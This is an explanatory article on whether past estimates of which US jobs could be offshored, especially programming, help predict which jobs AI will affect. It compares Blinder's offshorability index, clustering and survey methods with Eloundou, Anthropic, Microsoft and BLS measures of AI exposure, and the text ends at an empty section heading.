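# Does the history of software offshoring predict the spread of AI automation?

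## What are offshoring and AI exposure, and why compare them?

Offshoring is the movement of work to another country, usually one where wages are lower. Manufacturers did it first, but from the 1990s onward US and European firms also offshored office work, and software was among the first kinds to move. In the 2000s, economists tried to estimate how many jobs could follow, and some put the figure at a quarter or more of all US employment. A second round of estimates, of how much office work artificial intelligence (AI) could do, began in the 2020s. Computer programmers ranked near the top of both sets of estimates. Writers on AI now cite offshoring as evidence about AI, some to reassure readers and others to warn them.

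### Moving work abroad

Offshoring and outsourcing are different decisions, though programmers often say "outsourcing" when they mean offshoring. A firm offshores when it moves work to another country, whether to its own staff there or to a supplier. It outsources when it buys work from another firm, at home or abroad. A US software company that opens a development office in Bangalore is offshoring but not outsourcing, because it employs the programmers there. A hospital in Ohio that pays a contractor in the next town to maintain its billing system is only outsourcing. The arrangements that alarmed US programmers in the 2000s often involved both, as when a US company hired an Indian supplier such as Infosys.

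The usual motive for offshoring is wage arbitrage, which means profiting from the difference in what the same work costs in two places. Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours to write, and a programmer costs $100 an hour in Seattle and $30 in Hyderabad. Moving the work to Hyderabad saves the firm $70,000. Coordination cost, the extra expense of specifying, supervising, checking and correcting work at a distance, reduces that saving. If a Seattle programmer spends 200 hours on coordination, the saving falls to $50,000.

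Wage gaps of this kind are old, so they cannot explain why office work began to move when it did. In *Offshore Outsourcing*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2005) attributed the timing to technology. Communication had become cheap, and standard software packages had simplified office tasks that people once considered very complex.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

An occupation is a set of tasks. A computer programmer writes code, tests it, documents it and asks clients what the program should do, and some of these tasks are much easier for somebody else to take over than others. O\*NET, a US government database, is the country's standard list of such tasks and covers around 800 occupations.

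Offshorability is how easily a job could be done from abroad. It describes the job, not the skill of the person who holds it. A programmer who writes payroll software to a written specification has a highly offshorable job, but a technician who replaces failed disks in an office server room does not. A job can be highly offshorable even if the employer never moves it abroad.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. For example, a worker with ten tasks, seven of which AI could do, has 70 percent exposure. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of a Washington think tank, agreed to this simple calculation in Economic Innovation Group's podcast interview *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026). Most studies refine it with a scale that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2023, based on whether a large language model, the kind of AI system that produces text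 and code, could cut the time for a task by at least half. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would need further software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

An imaginary programmer spends half the week writing code (score 1), a fifth testing it against the company's own systems (0.5) and the rest in meetings about what to build (0). Weighting each score by time gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6, or 60 percent exposure.

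That figure is theoretical because it rests on a judgment of what the technology could do, whereas observed exposure is based on what people use it for. The most widely circulated version comes from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Their measure starts with the Eloundou ratings and counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough in their work. A task that users hand over entirely gets full weight, and one they do with Claude gets half. If the imaginary programmer's colleagues use Claude only for code, and always work alongside it, the 60 percent falls to 25 percent.

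The gap between the two measures is also large in real data. For computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory report theoretical exposure of 94 percent and observed exposure of 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent. The theoretical ratings reflect language models from early 2023, so they probably understate what later models can do. The observed ratings come from one company's product, and heavy use of it for coding may raise programmers' ranking.

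Exposure to AI can also help a worker. Jed Kolko, a former US under secretary of commerce, points out in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that a programmer whose tasks are exposed may lose them to a machine or may get more done. Offshorability is less ambiguous, because the domestic worker no longer does a task that moves abroad, although the worker may then move on to something better.

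Average exposure can also hide bottlenecks, as *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains in a review of exposure research. Two occupations with the same average exposure can face quite different futures if the remaining tasks in one of them limit how fast the work gets done. Suppose two programmers each have 60 percent exposure. One spends the other 40 percent of the job on unrelated chores. The other spends it reviewing every line before release, so the product can't ship faster than that programmer can read the code, however quickly it is written.

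Estimates of automation risk can also depend on whether researchers score whole occupations or the tasks within them. An earlier forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne scored 702 whole occupations and found 47 percent of them at high risk of automation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that when other economists scored the tasks within occupations, the high-risk share fell to between 9 and 14 percent across the rich countries of the OECD.

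### Why the comparison suggests itself

Service offshoring and AI both affect people who work at a screen. Neither an overseas worker nor a language model can cut someone's hair. Ozimek observes that exposure to AI starts to climb once a worker spends most of the day at a computer, and the jobs that firms could send to India in the 2000s were largely of that sort, because the work could be sent as files. Programming is an especially clear example because the instructions and the product are both text, and a buyer can receive the product in much the same form from Hyderabad or a data center.

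This sets both apart from the China shock, the concentrated loss of US factory jobs after imports from China rose in the 1990s and 2000s. *AI versus the China Shock*, an Economic Innovation Group paper Ozimek co-wrote, reports that only about 5 percent of American workers, all in manufacturing, were in industries where Chinese imports rose by at least 15 percentage points as a share of output.

Both threats also prompted large estimates of the jobs at risk. The economist Alan Blinder (2009) ranked every US occupation by offshorability and found roughly a quarter of jobs vulnerable. The consultancy Forrester forecast that one in nine jobs in the US information technology industry would move overseas by 2010, according to a passage quoted in *Why Is Forever*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror. According to the same passage, offshoring had so far taken less than 1 percent of jobs.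 Some programmers feared worse than Forrester. In *Stop Whining About Outsourcing!*, the computer scientist David Patterson mocked a "domino theory" in which Americans worried about India, Indians about China and the Chinese about the Czech Republic.

The most quoted figures on AI exposure come from the Eloundou paper. As the economist Alex Imas summarizes them in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, around 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could see half or more affected. The Economic Innovation Group's analysis, which also uses the Eloundou approach, puts 27 percent of workers at half or more. At a threshold of 90 percent of tasks, the share falls below 1 percent. The size of the group at risk therefore depends heavily on the threshold an analyst chooses, and nobody yet knows which threshold is right.

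Forecasts of outright job loss have been bolder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI would eliminate more than half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. By 2026 he was talking about higher productivity instead. In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, the columnist Parmy Olson describes this change of tone as dizzying.

### Who draws the comparison, and to what end

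Massenkoff and McCrory open their report with the offshoring record. They write that past attempts to foresee disruption give "reason for humility", and their main example is Blinder's estimate. Citing a 2019 retrospective by Ozimek, they report that most of the jobs Blinder marked as vulnerable had kept growing at a healthy rate a decade later. They also note that the government's occupational forecasts have added little to a straight-line projection of past trends, and that economists still dispute how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports eliminated.

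The paper uses this record mainly to justify a method, though the record can also be read as reassurance. If economists struggled to see the effects of earlier shocks even in hindsight, it makes sense to settle on a measure of AI's effects before they appear, and to keep checking it. The paper allows that AI's impact may turn out to be unmistakable, in which case nobody will need the measure. It is fair to ask whether researchers at a company that sells AI have an interest in calming fears about it, though the company's chief executive had issued one of the most alarming forecasts. The magazine The Argument later expressed similar humility in an article on why monthly job figures cannot show what caused a layoff.

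Matt Blodgett (2025), in *Copilot Is Outsourcing 2.0*, recalls executives who hoped to replace their engineers with cheaper ones abroad and ended up with "a modest incremental reduction" in costs. Blodgett expects the same of AI coding tools, because typing code is a small part of what a good engineer does. The developer who blogs as Ayende, in *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, agrees that typing code is not the hard part, and argues that programmers who use AI must specify the work precisely and review the results carefully, as clients of offshore teams had to. But Ayende also thinks that code which once took six months might now take six hours. Blodgett could therefore be wrong about the savings even if typing code is a small part of the job. If writing code becomes nearly free, the savings depend on how much specifying and checking remains, and on whether AI takes over some of that too.

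Others draw political lessons from globalization. In *Being proactive on AI can head off mistakes of globalization*, the commentator Bruce Stokes (2025) urges governments to prepare for job losses whether or not the forecasts are accurate. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes much of AI as outsourcing under a new name, with the same promised savings that few companies achieve.

Some writers think the history of offshoring is a misleading guide to AI. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, who posts as keeda, accepted that working with AI closely resembles working with an offshore team. But keeda argued that offshoring had displaced few local programmers because firms moved their own staff to harder work when they sent routine work abroad, and because demand for new software was high enough to provide work for everybody. With AI, keeda wrote, displacement "could be much more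 real and long-lasting", because one expert with a set of AI agents might do both the harder and the routine work. The comment includes no data, but its argument is precise. It challenges only the first reason, so the effect on jobs depends largely on whether demand for software keeps growing as fast as its cost falls.

Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, raised a similar worry before language models were widely used. Baldwin's book *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) treats remote foreign workers and AI as a single force that would disrupt white-collar work much faster than earlier shocks disrupted factory work. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Baldwin said the displacement might happen at the fastest pace in history. On this view, the slow offshoring of the 2000s is a poor guide because it was only the beginning. But the book is itself a confident forecast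 about office jobs, the kind of prediction that Massenkoff and McCrory advise readers to distrust.

### Which jobs, how many, and how fast

In a review of the research for Brookings, Kolko asks economists to be open about which historical experiences they find useful. Kolko suggests that the transition to AI might resemble past ones even if AI's eventual effect is unlike that of any earlier technology. A precedent can therefore be useful on some points and not others, so with offshoring it helps to ask separately which jobs are affected, how many, how fast, and in what form.

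The China shock shows why predicting which industries will be affected needs to be separated from predicting what will happen to their workers and towns. Economists knew that trade with China would produce losers, but by Ozimek's account they didn't foresee that whole towns would fail to recover and some workers would stop working altogether. A forecaster in 2000 could have named the right industries and still given bad advice by missing these effects.

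Two checks can help show whether offshoring predicts which jobs AI will affect. The first is whether the occupations that Blinder rated offshorable also have high AI exposure. A rank correlation measures this by comparing the order of two lists, from -1 (reversed) to +1 (identical). The second is whether highly offshorable occupations fared worse than the rest. If the two lists match but Blinder's ratings predicted little, the match is not much help in foreseeing what AI will do.

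A quarter of jobs looked movable offshore, but most of them stayed. We can discount estimates of how many jobs AI could automate in the same way only if whatever held offshoring back will also hold AI back. Growing demand for software might, but time zones and rising wages in Bangalore will not.

The speed and form of change are harder to predict from a past episode. A decade after Blinder's ranking, Ozimek found that a growing share of people in easily offshored jobs were working from home, according to a news report excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*. The work had left the office, as Blinder's reasoning implied it could, but had mostly stayed in the country. To offshore its programming, a firm had to find a supplier, agree on a contract and teach the supplier its business. A programmer can start using an AI tool the same day, though Kolko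 expects that firms may need years to reorganize around it.

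## How did economists decide which jobs could be offshored?

Blinder estimated that about a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. He based this on job descriptions because nobody had a reliable count of the jobs that had already moved, though patchy evidence suggested that few jobs outside manufacturing had. He first circulated his ranking of jobs in a 2007 Princeton working paper, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, and published a fuller version in 2009. Other economists used different methods and mostly reached similar totals, but they often disagreed about which jobs could be offshored.

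### Personal and impersonal services

The idea behind the ranking comes from a 2006 essay by Blinder. The essay divided services into personal ones, which require the worker's presence, and impersonal ones, which a worker can deliver electronically over long distances with little or no loss of quality. Driving a taxi and arguing a case in court are personal services, while entering data and writing computer code are impersonal. The division has little to do with skill, since janitors and surgeons both provide personal services, and call center operators and scientists both provide impersonal ones.

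In the essay, Blinder applied this division to whole industries and guessed that 42 to 56 million jobs, or 30 to 40 percent of the total, might be movable. But a single industry can contain both movable and immovable jobs. The essay treated health care as mostly immune to offshoring, although some medical transcription and insurance claims processing had already gone abroad. It treated all of manufacturing as movable, although a manufacturer's top managers and advertising staff would probably stay. For the 2007 paper, Blinder started again, using occupations instead of industries.

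### Three questions and an index

Blinder and a research assistant, Yanliang Miao, worked through the O\*NET entries for 799 occupations. They split some large and varied occupations, which brought the total to 817, and asked up to three yes-or-no questions about each.

1. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States? If so, as with a dentist or a farmer, the job is non-offshorable.
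2. If not, must the worker be physically close to the rest of the work unit? An editor need not be, so an editor's job is highly offshorable.
3. If the worker must be close to the unit, must the whole unit be in the United States? A factory can move abroad with everybody in it, so most factory jobs are offshorable. An oil field can't, so oil field jobs are hard to offshore.

Each answer fixed a range on an index from 0 to 100.

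| Category | Index | Occupations | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Computer programmers, data entry keyers, actuaries |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Most factory workers, software engineers, accountants |
| Hard to offshore | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Travel agents, stock clerks, oil field workers |
| Non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Nurses, taxi drivers, college professors |

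To place an occupation within its range, Blinder and Miao looked mainly at its tasks and work activities. O\*NET scores the importance of 41 standard activities to each occupation from 0 to 100. "Assisting and caring for others" scores 84 for child care workers and 4 for data entry keyers. The more important such personal activities were, the lower the index. Blinder and Miao set aside O\*NET's data on knowledge and skills, because knowing that a job requires deductive reasoning, for example, does not help determine whether somebody could do it from abroad.

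Financial analysts were a borderline case. They build spreadsheets, make forecasts and keep up with developments. Their most important activities are analyzing data (rated 96 for importance), getting information (94), and using computers and processing information (92 each), none of which requires physical presence. Selling (62) and working directly with the public (28) matter less, so Blinder gave financial analysts an offshorability score of 76, the lowest in the highly offshorable range.

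Sales managers resolve customers' complaints, monitor their preferences and direct sales. Their top activities, such as organizing work and using computers, did not clearly show whether the job could be offshored. But selling scores 78 and working with the public 74. Blinder gave the job a score of 26, the lowest in the hard-to-offshore range.

No formula connects these scores to the index. "Establishing and maintaining interpersonal relationships", which Blinder treated as a mark of personal service, scores 84 for both occupations, yet they are 50 places apart on the scale. Blinder was open about making other choices arbitrarily, such as fixing a standard factory job at 68 and rating managers below the people they manage. The published list does not always follow the stated rules. According to the paper, computer engineers are more offshorable than computer operators, but its appendix gives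 operators 75 and software engineers 74.

Software engineers' score of 74 matters for the history of software because they outnumbered programmers, who shared the top score of 100 with data entry keyers. In 2004 there were 389,000 programmers, while the two occupations that Blinder listed as software engineers had 777,000 workers. Blinder put software engineers in the same category as factory workers, which implied that they needed to be near their colleagues but that a whole team could move abroad.

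### What the index showed

Blinder's count of offshorable jobs depended on the index cutoff. Counting every occupation that scored 51 or more gave 22.2 percent of 2004 jobs, or 28.9 million. A cutoff of 37 gave 25.6 percent, and a cutoff of 26 gave 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million. Blinder thought the cutoff of 51 was clearly too restrictive because it left out travel agents and file clerks, which scored 50. His best guess was 26 to 29 percent of jobs.

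*Service-providing occupations, offshoring, and the labor market* (Moncarz, Wolf and Wright, 2008), by three economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that about 9 million of the 38 million jobs Blinder counted as offshorable were in production, construction and extraction. Offshoring those jobs depends little on the internet. Blinder's highly offshorable category, the jobs that a worker could do alone from anywhere, made up only 6 percent of employment. Comparing his "quarter of all jobs" with an estimate of AI exposure is therefore partly a comparison of factory work with office work.

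Blinder found almost no relation between offshorability and skill among the 291 occupations that received a detailed rating. The rank correlation was +0.08 with education and 0.01 with wages. Nearly all of these occupations were rated "hard to offshore" or more offshorable, so the correlations don't show whether offshorable jobs as a group need more schooling than the rest.

Offshorability could also affect pay before any job moved. The Economic Policy Institute's *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* argued that the availability of workers abroad adds to the supply of labor and holds down wages. Blinder tested for this by grouping occupations into bands by offshorability index and comparing their wages after allowing for education. Only the top band, with an index of 86 or more and 5.7 million workers, showed a statistically significant wage penalty, of about 14 percent. This is weak evidence,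 because the p-value was 0.04 and, with seven bands to test, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in four.

### Potential jobs and normal progress

People who later quoted the figure often left out two of Blinder's caveats. The index measures the potential for offshoring, and Blinder expected only a fraction of the offshorable jobs to move, just as the United States still had some textile and steel workers after decades of foreign competition. The index numbers are also rankings, not probabilities, so an index of 100 doesn't mean a job is twice as likely to leave as one with an index of 50.

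Blinder suggested in a Wall Street Journal interview that as many as 40 million jobs could be at risk over two decades, according to *"Fear" and Offshoring* (Jensen and Kletzer, 2008). The Cato Institute's *Offshore miscalculations* pointed out that his academic paper made a much more limited claim than his interviews.

Blinder also assumed that over the next decade or two the telephone, the internet and videoconferencing would keep improving, but that no unforeseen technology would arrive. Blinder thought it possible that a lifelike hologram of a professor in Bangalore could one day teach introductory economics at Princeton, but left such advances out and so rated college teaching non-offshorable. This made the estimate conservative as a measure of what might become possible. The assumption matters to anyone using Blinder's record to judge AI, because much of the argument about AI is over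 whether progress will be similarly steady and free of surprises.

### Would another rater agree?

Blinder abandoned his plan to rely on an objective index but still published one as a check. It used five O\*NET attributes that suggest a need for personal contact, such as caring for others and selling. O\*NET rates each attribute's importance to the job (*I*) and the level the job requires (*L*). Blinder combined the two as *I*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3) and added up the five results, with a lower total meaning a more offshorable job. For child care workers, caring for others has an importance of 84 and a level of 65, which gives 77. For data entry keyers, the ratings are 4 and 9, which gives 5.

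Across the 259 occupations with enough data, the rank correlation between this mechanical index and Blinder's own subjective one was only 0.16. The mechanical index ranked furniture finishers seventh, telemarketers 208th and proofreaders 234th. Telemarketers lost points for selling, even though they do all of it by phone. Blinder concluded that mechanical rankings are unreliable, but conceded that a skeptic could say the same of his subjective ranking.

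Blinder then hired a personnel professional with more than 12 years' experience, who rated the same occupations without seeing the first set of ratings. The two agreed on whether an occupation was offshorable at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. If each had chosen the same number of offshorable occupations at random, they would have agreed on 52 percent. Among the 202 occupations that both considered offshorable, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.38.

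The closest match to Blinder's ranking came from Harvard Business School, where 901 MBA students in 152 teams rated 20 occupations per team. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with his ranking, and they put the offshorable share of jobs between 21 and 42 percent. The 0.60 is not strictly comparable with the personnel expert's 0.38. The students rated each occupation more than 20 times on average, which should cancel out some individual quirks, and their list included all the easy cases, such as dentists and farmers. For two informed people judging the harder cases, 0.38 is probably the more realistic figure.

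### Looking at where people work

The economists J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer tried to avoid such judgments by looking at where jobs are located. Seattle has about 18 times as many software publishing jobs as you would expect from its population. People there don't use 18 times as much software, so the city must be selling it to other places. Jensen and Kletzer inferred that any service traded between American cities in this way could in principle be traded internationally too.

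Jensen and Kletzer measured clustering with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when jobs are spread in proportion to demand and approaches 1 when they are all in one place. If two regions each account for half the demand for a service, a 55–45 split of the jobs gives a coefficient of 0.05, and a 90–10 split gives 0.4. They treated anything below 0.1 as non-tradable.

Jensen and Kletzer's 2006 paper put 38 percent of workers in tradable occupations, according to Blinder. The employment shares in their 2010 chapter, *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, add up to about 28 percent. Their 2008 policy brief gives about 40 percent, but that figure counts everyone in a tradable industry, whatever their occupation.

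The method avoids personal judgment about each job, but it produces some strange results. Blinder noted that it rated lawyers and judges among the most tradable occupations, and data entry keyers, telephone operators and billing clerks as almost impossible to move. Every city needs clerks, so clerks don't cluster, even though a firm can easily send their work elsewhere. The 2010 chapter classes 93 percent of office and administrative support jobs as non-tradable. Jensen and Kletzer acknowledged that the method also makes the opposite error, rating manicurists and acupuncturists as tradable because they gather in big cities, although they have to touch their customers.

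Clustering also doesn't show whether jobs will move into or out of a country. In a comment printed with the chapter, Susan Collins (2010) asked when concentration signals vulnerability and when it signals strength, since an industry that clusters to share skills and suppliers may be about to export more. Jensen and Kletzer had made a similar point against Blinder. They estimated that only about a third of jobs in tradable services would face serious competition from low-wage countries, because the United States tends to export high-skill services, including software. VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable* likewise predicted that many more service jobs would move in both directions.

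Jensen and Kletzer responded to the odd results with a second index, which scored 457 service occupations on eleven O\*NET activities. Five of them, such as processing information, raised the score, and six, such as thinking creatively, lowered it. This moved data entry keyers up to seventh place and manicurists close to the bottom. It also put court reporters among the thirty most offshorable occupations and ranked astronomers twelfth, though Blinder had given them 30 out of 100. When Jensen and Kletzer sorted occupations into three classes by each method, only 41 percent landed in the same class both times, compared with about a third expected by chance.

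### Asking the workers

Blinder's index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, but one secretary may work entirely by phone and another may greet visitors all day. To capture such differences, Blinder and the Princeton labor economist Alan Krueger used a telephone survey of 2,513 people in the US labor force, conducted in the summer of 2008. They measured offshorability in three ways in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009).

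- Interviewers asked people directly whether they could do their job from a remote location. Counting half of the in-between answers, 25.3 percent of jobs were offshorable.
- They also asked how much face-to-face contact the job involved, and how far quality would suffer if the worker delivered the work from elsewhere. These answers implied 27.5 percent.
- Professional coders read each person's description of their work and rated the job on a five-point scale. Blinder and Krueger put the result at about 23 percent, after an allowance for better technology.

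All three results are close to a quarter, but they include different jobs. Coders rated 81 percent of production jobs offshorable, while the workers' own answers implied 14 or 28 percent, depending on the measure. Factory workers apparently answered that they had to be at the plant, without considering that the plant could move. For managers and business staff, the workers' answers implied that about half of the jobs were offshorable, but the coders rated only 16 percent that way. The coders' ratings matched the answers to the direct question in 70 percent of cases, compared with about 64 percent expected by chance.

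The wage penalty from Blinder's earlier study did not reappear. With education, experience and other characteristics held constant, the least offshorable jobs generally paid the lowest wages. Beyond that, the three measures showed no consistent pattern. None of them predicted whether a person had lost a job in the previous three years.

The survey had a response rate of 17.9 percent. A more basic problem is that its direct question asked about working remotely, not from abroad. Someone who could do the job from home in Ohio would answer yes, even if the job required an American license or a thorough knowledge of American customers.

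### The government's list

The BLS needed to allow for offshoring in its employment projections, so its economists drew up their own list. Moncarz and colleagues describe how they began with 515 service occupations and removed those with insurmountable barriers, such as barbers, security guards and judges. That left 160, with about 30 million jobs in 2007, or more than a fifth of employment. The BLS specialist on each occupation then answered four questions about it, worth one to four points each:

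- How easily can the worker's inputs and outputs travel, for example over the internet?
- How little does the work require interaction with other types of workers?
- How little does it depend on knowledge of local culture?
- How far can someone reduce it to a routine or a script?

Computer programmers, pharmacy technicians and parts salespersons all received the maximum score of 16. Blinder had given pharmacy technicians 32 out of 100 and rated parts salespersons non-offshorable. Someone who fills prescriptions at a local pharmacy seems harder to replace from abroad than a programmer. Presumably the specialists had mail-order pharmacies in mind, or a first step that should have removed such jobs did not.

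The BLS economists also warned that occupations with the same score did not necessarily face the same risk. Tax preparers scored 15, for instance, but software was making it easier for people to do their own taxes, so the occupation was more likely to lose work to software than to workers abroad.

The table shows how three of the methods treated the same office jobs.

| Occupation | Blinder (0–100) | Tradable by clustering, Jensen and Kletzer | BLS score (4–16) |
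|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | Yes | 16 |
| Data entry keyers | 100 | No | 16 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 95 | No | 15 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 84 | Yes | 13 |
| Payroll clerks | 67 | No | 15 |
| Paralegals | 51 | Yes | 13 |

The methods also differed on whether routine jobs were easier to offshore. The BLS raised a job's offshorability score for routine work, and Jensen and Kletzer's task index lowered it for creativity and problem-solving. But when Blinder and Krueger asked people how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks, those with routine jobs were no more likely to have offshorable ones. Based on workers' own answers, 18 percent of people with routine jobs had offshorable ones, compared with 32 percent of other workers.

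Programmers are the exception to most of these disagreements, but the agreement about them is weaker evidence than it looks. Blinder and Krueger gave the coders who rated jobs "computer programmer" as a model of an easily offshorable job, and their interviewers used the same example to explain the question. The BLS score was independent but odd. An occupation needs full marks on all four questions to score 16, so the BLS specialist must have considered programming highly routine and almost free of contact with other kinds of workers. That describes a programmer who codes to a finished specification, but not one who has to find out from clients what the program should do.

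## Are the jobs rated offshorable the same ones rated exposed to AI?

Only some jobs rated offshorable are also rated exposed to AI. Programmers and data entry keyers rank near the top of both lists. Welders and sewing machine operators have offshorable jobs but little exposure to language models, while college teachers are highly exposed although Blinder rated their work non-offshorable. The overlap is large among office jobs and almost absent among factory jobs. Its apparent size also depends on the AI exposure score, because researchers have measured exposure in nearly as many ways as they once measured offshorability.

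### Could a language model halve the time?

The most widely used score is still the Eloundou scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, which depends on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) explain in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that the score of 0.5 covers tasks that need more software built around the model, such as a link to the company's records, and tasks that need a model able to interpret images.

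The cutoff is a 50 percent time saving, so a task that AI shortens by 40 percent scores 0, and a task that it shortens by 55 percent scores the same as one it finishes in seconds. The score does not depend on whether the employer would still need the worker.

The rule also assumed a model that now looks primitive. Massenkoff and McCrory note that it could take in at most 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts. GPT-4 and experts on language models rated the tasks separately. GPT-4 scored 13.5 percent of tasks at 1 and 41.4 percent at 0.5, so more than half received some credit, but most of that credit depended on software that somebody still had to build.

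*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) lists 17 tasks for computer programmers, with an average score of 0.941. That is 16 points out of 17, so at least 15 of the tasks must have scored 1. All 11 tasks for mathematicians scored 1. Construction and extraction occupations averaged 0.069.

### Scores based on use

Anthropic's observed exposure measure replaces part of this judgment with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if it has at least 100 recorded uses for work and an Eloundou score of at least 0.5.

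Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match had any observed exposure to AI. These tasks are heavily concentrated in a few occupations. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, customer service representatives are second, and data entry keyers are third, at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have no observed exposure.

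Some of the gap between theoretical and observed exposure comes from legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. Authorizing drug refills got the top score in Eloundou's ratings, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anybody use Claude for it. Their filter also excludes any task that scored 0 in 2023 from observed exposure, however often people now use Claude for it. About 3 percent of Claude use was for such tasks, so the filter has excluded little so far.

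Microsoft's measure, described in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), is instead based on 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. The researchers used a language model to match each conversation to any of 332 work activities that O\*NET lists across occupations. They did this once for what the user wanted to achieve and again for what the AI did. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam, the user's activity is maintaining equipment and the AI's is explaining how to do it.

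Tomlinson and colleagues count an activity if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. For each one, they multiply three numbers: the activity's weight in the occupation, the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up 30 percent of a job and the two shares are 80 and 50 percent, it adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the job's score. Even a job made up entirely of such activities would score only 0.40, which is why the scores look low. The highest group average, for media and communication workers, is 0.38. Tomlinson and colleagues advise using the scores to compare occupations, because the level of the scores depends strongly on the 0.05 percent cutoff.

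Many occupations share the same activities, so a job can score highly even if nobody in it uses Copilot. Hotel porters and bellhops score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29, presumably because part of their job is answering guests' questions. Anthropic's measure uses tasks specific to each occupation, which makes such results less likely.

### The government's four categories

In the 2000s the BLS had its own specialists rate which service jobs could move abroad. For AI it combined other people's ratings. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which came out in August 2026 with the job projections for 2025 to 2035, sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. They draw on five sources:

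- the Eloundou ratings;
- ratings by Eisfeldt and three co-authors, who had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, apply the Eloundou rule;
- an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who asked survey respondents whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require;
- Anthropic's observed exposure;
- Microsoft's score from Copilot use.

The first three measures are theoretical and the other two reflect use. The BLS converted each score to a percentile, the share of occupations that scored lower on the same measure. For each occupation, it took the median of the three theoretical percentiles and the median of the two from use, then used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into four groups. For example, an occupation with theoretical percentiles of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 and use percentiles of 0.81 and 0.99 would have a median of 0.90 for each, near the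 top on both.

The method uses percentiles, so the categories only rank occupations against each other. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, each occupation would stay in the same category. The BLS says that "very high" does not mean that employment will fall, and that the theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

The five sources are also not fully independent. Eisfeldt's team used the Eloundou rule, and Anthropic's measure excludes any task that the Eloundou ratings scored 0. Three of the five therefore rely on the same assumptions about what AI can do, and if those assumptions are wrong about an occupation, the median could easily be wrong too.

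### How far the scores disagree

The AI scores rank occupations in a broadly similar order. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between a score for exposure to language models and the index by Felten and co-authors, even though that index uses data from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The Eloundou ratings have an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with Microsoft's scores and a rank correlation of 0.70 with Anthropic's. People who rated offshorability agreed less. The nearest equivalent is the correlation of 0.38 between Blinder's ratings and his personnel expert's, though that figure leaves out easy cases such as roofers and dishwashers, which are included in the AI correlations and raise them.

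The number of exposed workers remains uncertain even where the ratings agree on the order. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers whose occupations score above 0.5 and varied the credit for tasks that need extra software or image recognition. The Eloundou ratings give 36.2 million workers, or 27.7 percent, with the usual half credit, 5.5 million with no credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. That is a range of about 4 to 57 percent, while Blinder's estimate moved only from 22 to 29 percent of jobs between his strictest and loosest cutoffs. The right credit depends on whether software that nobody has built yet should count as exposure today, which data cannot settle.

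Single occupations can also move a long way. Mouchel and colleagues rated every task again with seven newer open models. They told the models to assume a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. They also supplied news reports and research on AI, and had the models split each task into parts and judge it by the part that takes up most of the time. After an adjustment to match Claude use, the scores changed as follows:

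| Occupation | Eloundou ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The newer ratings are lower for jobs that involve physical work or being in the same room as other people, and higher for jobs that consist of working with documents. They may be too cautious, because the seven models are small and were rating what much larger ones can do. The adjustment also favors occupations that already use Claude. The old and new ratings still have a rank correlation of 0.91 over all occupations, although they disagree completely about court reporters.

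The largest disagreement is between recent AI scores and earlier forecasts of automation. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, explains that measures of computerization pointed to repetitive, lower-paid jobs, while newer measures point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. For instance, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) closely matches the Eloundou ratings but correlates negatively with the Frey and Osborne forecast. A comparison of offshorability with "automation risk" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which generation of scores it uses.

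### The two ratings side by side

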